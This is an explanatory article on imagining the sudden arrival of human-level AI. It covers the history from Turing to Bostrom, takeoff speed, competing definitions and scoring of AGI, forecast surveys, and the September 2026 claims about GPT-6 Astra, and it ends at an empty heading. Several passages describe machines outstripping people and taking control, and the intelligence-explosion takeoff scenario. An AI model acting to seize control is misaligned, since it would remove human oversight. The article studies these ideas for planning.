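# Imagining the sudden arrival of human-level AI: definitions, consequences and use in planning

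## What does the thought experiment ask, and who has asked it?

The thought experiment is to consider what would happen if machines able to do what humans can do appeared soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. Mathematicians, philosophers, company executives and policy researchers have worked on versions of this question since the mid-twentieth century. Most of them now call such machines human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). The two terms mean roughly the same thing, though AGI emphasizes breadth. A chess program that can beat every human still doesn't count, because it can do nothing else.

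The exercise has three parts. The supposition specifies what arrives, including whether it is one machine or millions, whether it is as able as an ordinary adult or as the best scientists, and whether it is cheap or expensive to run. The background is everything the author leaves unchanged, usually today's governments, companies, laws and electricity supply. The inference is the reasoning from those two to the consequences. People who disagree about a conclusion have often started from different suppositions or backgrounds, and may still agree on the reasoning.

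The thought experiment usually assumes that AGI arrives in a world much like ours, an assumption that is easy to overlook. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* compares several routes to AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. On one route, AGI arrives while the main decision-making institutions still work roughly as they do now. On another, AI has already sped up the economy before AGI arrives, so AI is a far bigger political issue and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry. The two routes call for different preparations. For the first, Forethought advises getting ready to automate safety research and leaving most other problems until superintelligent AI can help with them.

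### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, put a version of the question to a general audience in 1951 on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. Most of his talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), was about whether a machine could think. He proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it. A schoolmaster would reward and punish the machine with two keys standing for pleasure and pain, and the machine would consult an index of its past choices and their results.

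At the very end, he asked his listeners to assume, "for the sake of argument", that such machines were possible, and to consider the consequences of building them. He thought intellectuals would object for fear of losing their jobs. They would probably be wrong to worry, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. But he expected that the machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

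That paragraph contains the whole thought experiment, but parts of it are undeveloped. Turing gave no date and said almost nothing about the surrounding world. He also moved from machines that think better than people to machines that rule them without explaining how one leads to the other.

Irving John Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, supplied a mechanism for the speed. He had sketched it as early as 1959, according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), but the widely quoted version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). That paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can.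 Its successor could do better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's supposition starts with a machine above human level, but he also considered one at human level. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a poor investment, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the price. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth 100,000 million pounds or more to the world, and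 Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He was unsure whether this value would be positive or negative, because the machine might secure human survival or make the human race redundant.

Good's argument is weakest where he says the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. A machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, and might need ten years to do it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, built much of his version around this uncertainty. In *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), he started from human-level AI and asked how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence, meaning machines far beyond human ability in general and not just at particular tasks. He called this transition the takeoff.

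He drew it as a curve of machine ability over time. The takeoff begins when the best machine reaches the "human baseline", the ability of a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom fixed both marks to the humanity of 2014, so that people growing cleverer in the meantime would not move them. The steepness of the curve depends on a ratio:

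rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. If effort doubles and recalcitrance stays the same, the machine improves twice as fast. If recalcitrance doubles too, the rate of improvement doesn't change. After what Bostrom called the crossover, most of the design effort comes from the machine, so a more intelligent machine also means more effort. If that effort grows in proportion to the machine's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in the same proportion, intelligence grows only linearly.

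Bostrom judged that recalcitrance would probably be low around human level and that a takeoff, if it came, would "likely be explosive". He also admitted that a change of such size and speed has no precedent "outside myth and religion", and that the formula remains qualitative until somebody says how to measure its terms. The formula can therefore help identify where people disagree, but it cannot settle the disagreement.

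Bostrom sorted takeoffs by what people could do during them. In a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, states could negotiate treaties, train experts and try one policy after another. In a moderate one, lasting months or years, they could use existing institutions to respond but would have no time to build new ones. In a fast one, lasting minutes, hours or days, they could rely only on preparations already in place. A few months is also fast for a legislature, so "fast takeoff" can conveniently cover anything from days to months.

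A discussion in an online reading group that went through the book chapter by chapter showed how much the inference depends on the supposition. Bostrom had argued that a new human-level machine might improve very quickly by reading the whole internet or by running on much more hardware. In the comments under *Superintelligence 6*, the post on this chapter, one participant replied that these gains would be huge for a machine that appeared fully formed at human level, but that a machine that had reached that level gradually would already have made them. This objection seems right as far as it goes, but it applies to Bostrom's assumption about the machine's starting state and doesn't affect his formula.

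### One machine or millions

If human-level AI is software, it is unlikely to arrive as a single copy, although Turing, Good and Bostrom all sometimes wrote of "a machine". Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, on large amounts of data until it performs well. This takes research, time and a great deal of computing power. Running one copy of the trained model takes only a small part of that computing power, so developers can run many. The number of copies depends on how many chips are available and who will pay for them.

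Salamon (2011) argued that once research has produced the first AI, making more only requires copying it, so the population can grow until it fills the available hardware. Buyers would stop adding copies when another one would earn less than its computing cost. Bostrom contrasted this with humans, who reproduce slowly and whose children start out helpless and remember nothing their parents learned. He imagined a billion copies of a program pooling their memories every hour, but noted that this would work only if they stored their knowledge in a common format.

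Copying a machine adds workers without making any of them more capable, so a million copies of a mediocre chemist may still fail to find what one excellent chemist would. But because copying is possible, people who imagine one human-level machine nearly always end up imagining a large new workforce. Much of what they infer about jobs, research and military power comes more from the size of that workforce than from the ability of each member.

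Recent versions of the thought experiment specify numbers from the start. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses", 50 million strong, materializing in about 2027, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI agents taking over programming and what might follow. The same group's *Plan A* (2026) begins similarly, then describes what would happen if the United States handled the situation well. The RAND Corporation, an American policy research organization, has staged the arrival of human-level AI as a crisis game in which participants play government decision-makers. Nearcasting means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's.

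### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes a possible future without assigning it a probability, while a forecast is a claim about how likely something is or when it will happen. Critics of these exercises often object that nothing of the kind will happen soon. They may be right, but they are disputing a forecast that the exercises don't make.

A forecast of human-level AI and the thought experiment estimate different probabilities. Let A be the arrival of human-level AI by some date, B the rest of the world as the thought experiment describes it, and C a consequence, such as mass unemployment within a year. A forecaster estimates P(A). Someone doing the thought experiment estimates P(C | A, B), the probability of mass unemployment given that human-level AI has arrived in that world. A person can therefore accept the second estimate while putting P(A) at only 1%, or put P(A) at 99%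 and have no idea what the consequences would be. The date of arrival still matters to the thought experiment, because the later human-level AI arrives, the less the world will resemble B and the less useful the answer will be.

In his paper, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His technical guesses were mixed. He expected the machine to be an artificial neural network that learned from positive and negative reinforcement, which describes modern systems fairly well. He also suggested that its artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters, which modern systems don't use. People still discuss his scenario of machines designing better machines, a quarter of a century after the date he gave for it.

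Many of his contemporaries had the reverse problem, in that they made a forecast but hardly considered what would follow. Bostrom recounts that from the 1940s on, people often expected machines with general human intelligence in about twenty years, yet the pioneers of the field mostly gave no thought to what might happen after that or to any danger in it.

Bostrom avoided forecasting a date. In the preface to his book, he says he is not arguing that a breakthrough is near, and when reviewers read that argument into it anyway, he wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that he had no strong opinion about the timing. But in the same article he called human-level machine intelligence "very likely" if science keeps progressing, and his book also forecasts how fast the takeoff would be if such machines arrive. Few versions of the exercise are pure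 scenarios. *AI 2027* made predictions that people have since checked against events, while *Plan A*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, "isn't another prediction" but a wish list, so it shouldn't be judged by whether it comes true.

This doesn't justify studying every imaginable future. The usual reason for studying this one is that the stakes are so high. Bostrom held that an intelligence explosion would deserve the most serious study even if its probability were known to be moderately small. That argument still needs a supposition clear enough to reason from and a sound inference, and people dispute whether it has either.

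People disagree about what "human-level" means. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, pointed out that a machine at least as good as people at every mental skill would be far better at many of them, so the first "human-level" machine might look nothing like a human. They also disagree about whether one system could suddenly leap to human ability while the world has hardly changed (the "brain in a box" scenario), or whether AI would remake much of the economy before reaching that level. People who agree on both points can still differ over whether the exercise helps anyone plan.

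## What does "human-level" mean?

Anyone who calls an AI "human-level" has to decide which humans it matches, at which tasks, at what cost and speed, and with how much help. These decisions change the thought experiment, because a machine that matches an average adult at office work might arrive decades earlier than one that beats the best surgeons and plumbers for less than their wages, and would have different consequences.

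### Which humans, which tasks and at what cost

Bostrom's baseline was a representative adult. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a "well-educated adult". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a more demanding definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must outperform a professional who is better than 90% of people in the same job.

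*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". If those workers include the best in each field, machines have to beat the best surgeon at surgery and the best translator at translation. No single human can do that, so an AI could be more capable than any person and still fall short of HLMI.

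Most definitions cover only cognitive tasks. In *Position* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that physical skill makes a system more general but shouldn't be a requirement. Some people would require it. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine could go into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which excludes unpaid work and may or may not include physical jobs such as plumbing.

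It can also be hard to tell whether a machine has done a task as well as a person. AI Impacts asks what to conclude if AI replaced every hairdresser but gave slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. If that doesn't count as human-level, AI could take over every job without being human-level. If it does, it is hard to know what else to count, because buyers already prefer many machine-made goods to handmade ones. Customers may also want a human for reasons unrelated to skill. A few diners who insist on human waiters would make little difference to the world, so it seems wrong to say that human-level AI hasn't arrived just because of them. The HLMI definition deals with this by excluding anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

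*At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (Grace, 2015) points out that people use "human-level" both for AI that can do what a human does at any price and for AI that can do it at a human's price. The first could plausibly come years before the second, yet people often imagine them arriving together. An AI that does one person's work for $10 billion a year would alarm governments and might be dangerous, but it wouldn't put anyone out of work. Mass unemployment and very fast economic growth would require AI that costs about as much as a human. AI Impacts noted that few AI applications cost more than ten times as much as a human to run, which suggests a short gap between the two. It warned, however, that an early human-level system could be an exception and might also be very slow.

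The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows a system to cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. A system that replaced a $100,000-a-year analyst for $400,000 a year would meet that limit but fail the HLMI definition, which requires machines to be cheaper than people.

"Unaided machines" presumably excludes human assistance, but it leaves open whether the machine may use a search engine or keep notes. People use tools too, and few accountants would do well without a spreadsheet. An AI that forgets every conversation but can write to a file and read it back the next day arguably has a form of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test the underlying abilities, so they were wary of tasks that a system could pass by using one ability to compensate for lacking another.

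Finally, some definitions require only that machines could do the work, while others require that they do it. Morris and colleagues argue for the first kind, because laws or customs might keep a capable system out of use. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, lists some definitions based on economic effects, such as earning $100 billion in profit. A capable AI doctor that no hospital may legally employ would meet a definition based on potential, but it would earn nothing towards one based on profit.

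### Why the first human-level AI would be superhuman

If "human-level" means at least as good as a human at everything, an AI reaches human level only when its worst skill does. The first such AI would be far better than people at many other skills, because AI skills improve at different rates and some reach human level years before the last one does. Grace's example was arithmetic, which a human-level AI built in 2015 would have done much better than humans from the start. Researchers call such a mix of strengths and weaknesses a jagged profile.

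This makes "human-level" a poor threshold for safety, because an AI could have the particular abilities needed to cause harm or transform society while lacking many others. A system that can break into computer networks on its own doesn't need to recognize faces or understand a novel to do damage. If AI could do 80% of jobs and none of the rest, the economy would change enormously before anyone could call the AI human-level. Morris and colleagues add that the order in which an AI learns skills matters, and give the example of a system that learns chemical engineering before sound ethical reasoning.

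An AI may be able to do a job without the skill a human would use for it, so lacking that skill doesn't necessarily rule out doing the job. When chess programs first beat the best players, the grandmasters probably still had better intuition about positions. The programs won because they could search through far more moves. Go programs that could beat top professionals still had a weakness that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. In research, an AI without a good scientist's sense of which ideas are promising might compensate by trying all of them. But this might not work, because some experiments are slow or expensive, and the tasks that still required a human would then limit the pace of research.

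Human-level ability is not always enough to have a large effect. One AI researcher exactly as good as a human researcher would speed up its field about as much as one new employee. A larger effect would have to come from greater numbers, higher speed, lower cost or the areas in which the AI is already superhuman.

The threshold is still useful. If some combination of human abilities is enough to cause a catastrophe, an AI with every human ability has that combination. Human-level AI is therefore roughly the latest point at which such abilities could appear, and people are wrong to treat it as the earliest.

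### How quickly machines have crossed the human range

People differ greatly in skill, so "human-level" covers a range, which a machine might cross quickly or slowly. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) found that game-playing programs usually took decades to cross it. The paper was testing the common view that the crossing would be quick because an ordinary person and Albert Einstein have such similar brains.

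Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human's rating, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). A program from 1957 had an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, of around 800, which is typical of a beginner. That number is rough because it comes from a published graph with no source. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but the best program's rating didn't exceed the best human's until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and Kasparov was at 2851. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558.

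In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace calculated that this took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017. AI Impacts found that programs also took more than 30 years to cross the range in draughts, and about 20 years to go from beginner to high professional level in StarCraft, a video game. In classifying photographs, programs needed only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

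Grace inferred that a general AI would also take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. If a general AI is a bundle of narrow skills that each improve gradually, its overall performance should improve gradually. She also gave reasons why games might be a poor guide. Doubling the hardware made chess programs only 30 to 60 Elo points stronger, while she estimated very roughly that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300. If general AI gains as much from extra hardware as brains seem to gain from size, it could get from one level to the other faster.

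AI can also cross the last part of the range much faster than the rest. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) calls Grace's evidence very convincing overall, but notes that Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to dominating the world's best in six months. Someone watching only for victories over professionals would have had almost no warning.

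A commenter on Grace's post raised a problem that may be more serious. The best chess players are both talented and highly trained, and training might account for most of the gap between them and beginners. If so, the chess record shows how long machines took to cover the effects of human practice, but it shows little about how long they would take to cross the range of general intelligence among equally trained people.

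More recent evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether AI suddenly becomes good at small groups of tasks or improves steadily at most of them. Experienced workers made over 60,000 judgments of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalog of occupations. Mertens and colleagues found mainly steady improvement, and it was also quick. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. These results fit Grace's view better than the alternative, although 15 months is a short period and the sample contains only tasks that language models can attempt. If the trend persists, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030, at a quality that is just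 good enough.

### Scoring an uneven machine

Morris and colleagues proposed their "Levels of AGI" in 2023. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill) and generality (how many tasks it can do that well). A system's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people fluent in English. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The levels above that are "Exceptional" and "Superhuman".

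To be Competent AGI, a system must reach the Competent level on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as only Emerging AGI, because they wrote short essays and simple code competently but did worse at most other tasks. That rating is now out of date, but the framework has lasted. Its weakness is that a system could be hopeless at a tenth of all tasks and still qualify, since it only has to be competent at most of them. Morris and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring the ability to learn new skills.

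Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the levels with a percentage. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of results on mental tests and which divides human intelligence into broad abilities. They chose ten:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
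- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. The test questions resemble those in human intelligence tests. To test long-term memory storage, for instance, a tester might ask the AI for the name of somebody it met yesterday, or for the ending of a novel draft it read the day before.

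GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have superseded both. GPT-5's scores varied widely by ability, from the full 10 points in mathematics and in reading and writing to 4 in working memory and 0 in storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure "human-level" and not "economy-level" AI. They leave out physical skills and specialized professional know-how, and they don't offer the score as a prediction of how many jobs AI could take.

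Adding up the ten scores is the same as averaging them, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Take a system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in memory storage. There are at least three ways to summarize it:

arithmetic mean = (9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90%

geometric mean = (100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0%

minimum = 0%

The system is nine-tenths of the way to AGI by the arithmetic mean, but it scores zero by the geometric mean and the minimum, because both are zero when any one ability is completely missing. These two measures differ once the system has a little memory.

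| Scores in the ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 100%, memory at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine at 100%, memory at 1% | 90.1% | 63.1% | 1% |
| All ten at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Raising the memory score from 0% to 1% lifts the geometric mean from 0% to 63% but barely changes the arithmetic mean. The minimum is just the memory score, so it would stay the same even if a system doubled its scores in the other nine domains.

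Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed replacing the arithmetic mean with a whole family of averages:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Mₚ is the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when p is −1. The harmonic mean penalises low scores even more than the geometric mean, so the system with 1% memory would score about 9%. As p falls toward minus infinity, Mₚ approaches the lowest domain score. Fourati averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. By his figures, GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure, compared with 58% on the simple average, and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with 27%.

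Fourati is right that a simple average can hide a crippling weakness, but his numbers look more precise than they are. A zero would break the formula for p below 0, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. That is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is 0. The result depends on which tiny number he chooses. With one zero among ten domains, making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the geometric mean, since 1,000^(1/10) is about 2.

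No average is correct for every purpose, because jobs combine abilities in different ways. The system without memory might answer one-off legal questions brilliantly, so even 90% would understate its ability to do that work. A family doctor who forgot every patient overnight would be dangerous, so the minimum is closer to the truth for that job, unless good written records can make up for the lack of memory.

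### Does the term name anything?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" does not refer to a formal property. People differ in ability, education and access to tools, so there is no single human to compare a machine with. Even if researchers agreed on one, that person's competence would not be general, because human competence is suited to the environments people live in. For example, people fail at large sums that any computer can do.

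Majumdar replaces the term with a statement that has five blanks to fill in:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI is undefined, and so neither true nor false, unless it specifies the system (A), the set of tasks (T), how often each task comes up (μ), the measure of performance (Π) and the budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tool use (B). Suppose a system answers every legal question correctly and fails at every plumbing job. The same system would have an average score of 90% if 90% of the tasks were legal questions, and 10% if 90% were plumbing jobs. Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI.

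This seems correct as a point about mathematics, but it proves less than it may appear to. "Healthy" has no formal definition either, and doctors still use the word. The argument is strongest against announcements that don't define AGI, and the claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived depended heavily on which definition the speaker had in mind.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose abandoning the term AGI. They argue that humans seem general only because people can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses being general with being good at everything. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything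 computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

They also consider the reply that a loosely defined term can still be a "North Star" that gives a field its direction. They answer that a wrong idea of the goal can lead researchers astray, for example into imitating humans when machines could do more useful things. That worry is fair for people choosing what to build, but it has less force for people imagining the consequences, who need the term mainly to raise a question. "What if machines could do most of what people do?" is clear enough to start on. The vagueness becomes a problem later, when somebody has to estimate unemployment, or when officials in a crisis exercise choose a response that depends on what they think has arrived. They then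 need to know the AI's price, which tasks it can do and how many copies there are, and they can specify these without settling what intelligence is.

### How the wording changes the dates

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. They asked some respondents about HLMI and others about the full automation of labor, defined as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

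This 69-year gap is odd. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but suggest several. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have pictured more physical work, or thought about when employers would really replace people, although the question expressly excluded economic deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), makes this last mistake when it describes the full-automation estimate as one that requires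 deployment.

The form of the question mattered even when the definition stayed the same. Respondents who gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the HLMI and full-automation answers. It reported a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, a range that represents the answers more faithfully than either median alone.

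Newer forecasts use other definitions, which makes them hard to compare with the 2023 survey or with one another. Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Someone with the median expert's views would reach a 50% chance overall between 2050 and 2065, because they would also allow a 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100.

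In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who had entered a forecasting exercise in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a narrower milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

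| What has to arrive | Who forecast it, and when | Median or most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines better and cheaper at every task | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, for up to five times the cost | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
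| AI better than humans at every cognitive task | Participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise | 2030 |
| AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 |

The definitions can't explain the whole spread, because the forecasters were different people answering at different times. People who join AI forecasting exercises tend to expect fast progress, but experts have recently underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4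 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours.

The public also gives very different answers to questions that might seem to be about the same thing. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. These answers can be consistent, since a machine with a jagged profile could make a Nobel-level discovery and still be unable to run a school kitchen. But people's answers to "Do you expect human-level AI by 2030?" would depend on whether they thought first of scientific discoveries or of their own work.

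Agreeing on a definition would reduce the disagreement but not end it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organizations and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

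## Had human-level AI arrived by late 2026?

In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived. Others who looked at the same model disagreed. Versions of the thought experiment tend to assume that everyone would notice human-level AI when it came, and the events of that autumn were a chance to test that assumption.

### The September claims

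OpenAI announced "Welcome to the AGI era" when it released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Greg Brockman, the company's president, was more tentative at a press briefing, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Gizmodo reported that he expected people looking back in a few years to date the creation of AGI to "about this time". OpenAI didn't officially call Astra AGI, but Brockman said he personally thought "we're there", according to Android Authority.

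He was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model that crossed most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. OpenAI had expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, he said, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and promised 400,000 more AI chips. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day. Huang profits when people buy chips to run AI, and TechSpot (2026) reported that this was his second such announcement of the year. The first time, it reported, he said "I think we've achieved AGI" on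 a podcast and then conceded that AI might not yet match human ability. Investors seemed unmoved by the second announcement, and Roytburg (2026) tried to explain why the market "doesn't care" in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had said what test Astra had passed, then compared the model with tests that researchers had proposed. These include Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test and a newer list of ten very different tasks from Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. For the imitation game, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists and that nobody had yet evaluated Astra on several abilities that researchers consider part of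 general intelligence.

The scores it did find ranged from 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. This spread shows that some benchmarks are harder for Astra than others, but it doesn't show where Astra is better or worse than a person, because that also depends on how people would score. Most adults, for example, would score zero on the mathematics.

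### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 does include a comparison with people. It is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and guess the goal. ARC Prize, the organization behind it, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so it counts how many actions a player needs. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

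ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it remembers between requests. The standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the provider adapter, Astra kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work.

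| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts, mattered a lot with the standard harness and hardly at all with the adapter. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and the maximum. So its difficulty with the standard harness was probably in deciding what to write down and in resuming from its notes, rather than in working out the games.

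Which score should count depends on the question. Comparing Astra with a rival's model requires the same harness for both. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. But the human players never lost their train of thought between moves, so the score with the adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. A company that bought Astra instead of hiring someone would also get the whole system, including whatever memory OpenAI provides. Brockman made a similar point about memory in general, telling Stratechery that it makes little difference whether an AI remembers by changing its internal numbers or by writing on a scratchpad, as long as it behaves like something that can learn.

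This makes the arrival of human-level AI harder to spot. Here a change of software raised an existing model's score from well short of perfect to almost perfect, whereas people usually imagine that human-level AI will come with a new model. An evaluator who tested only the standard version would have missed the improvement.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, so the same money would have bought almost 1,500 human attempts.

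ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world mostly lacks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of AGI, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new. He thought that because AGI is "general", there will probably never be a single test for it.

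### The case that it had arrived

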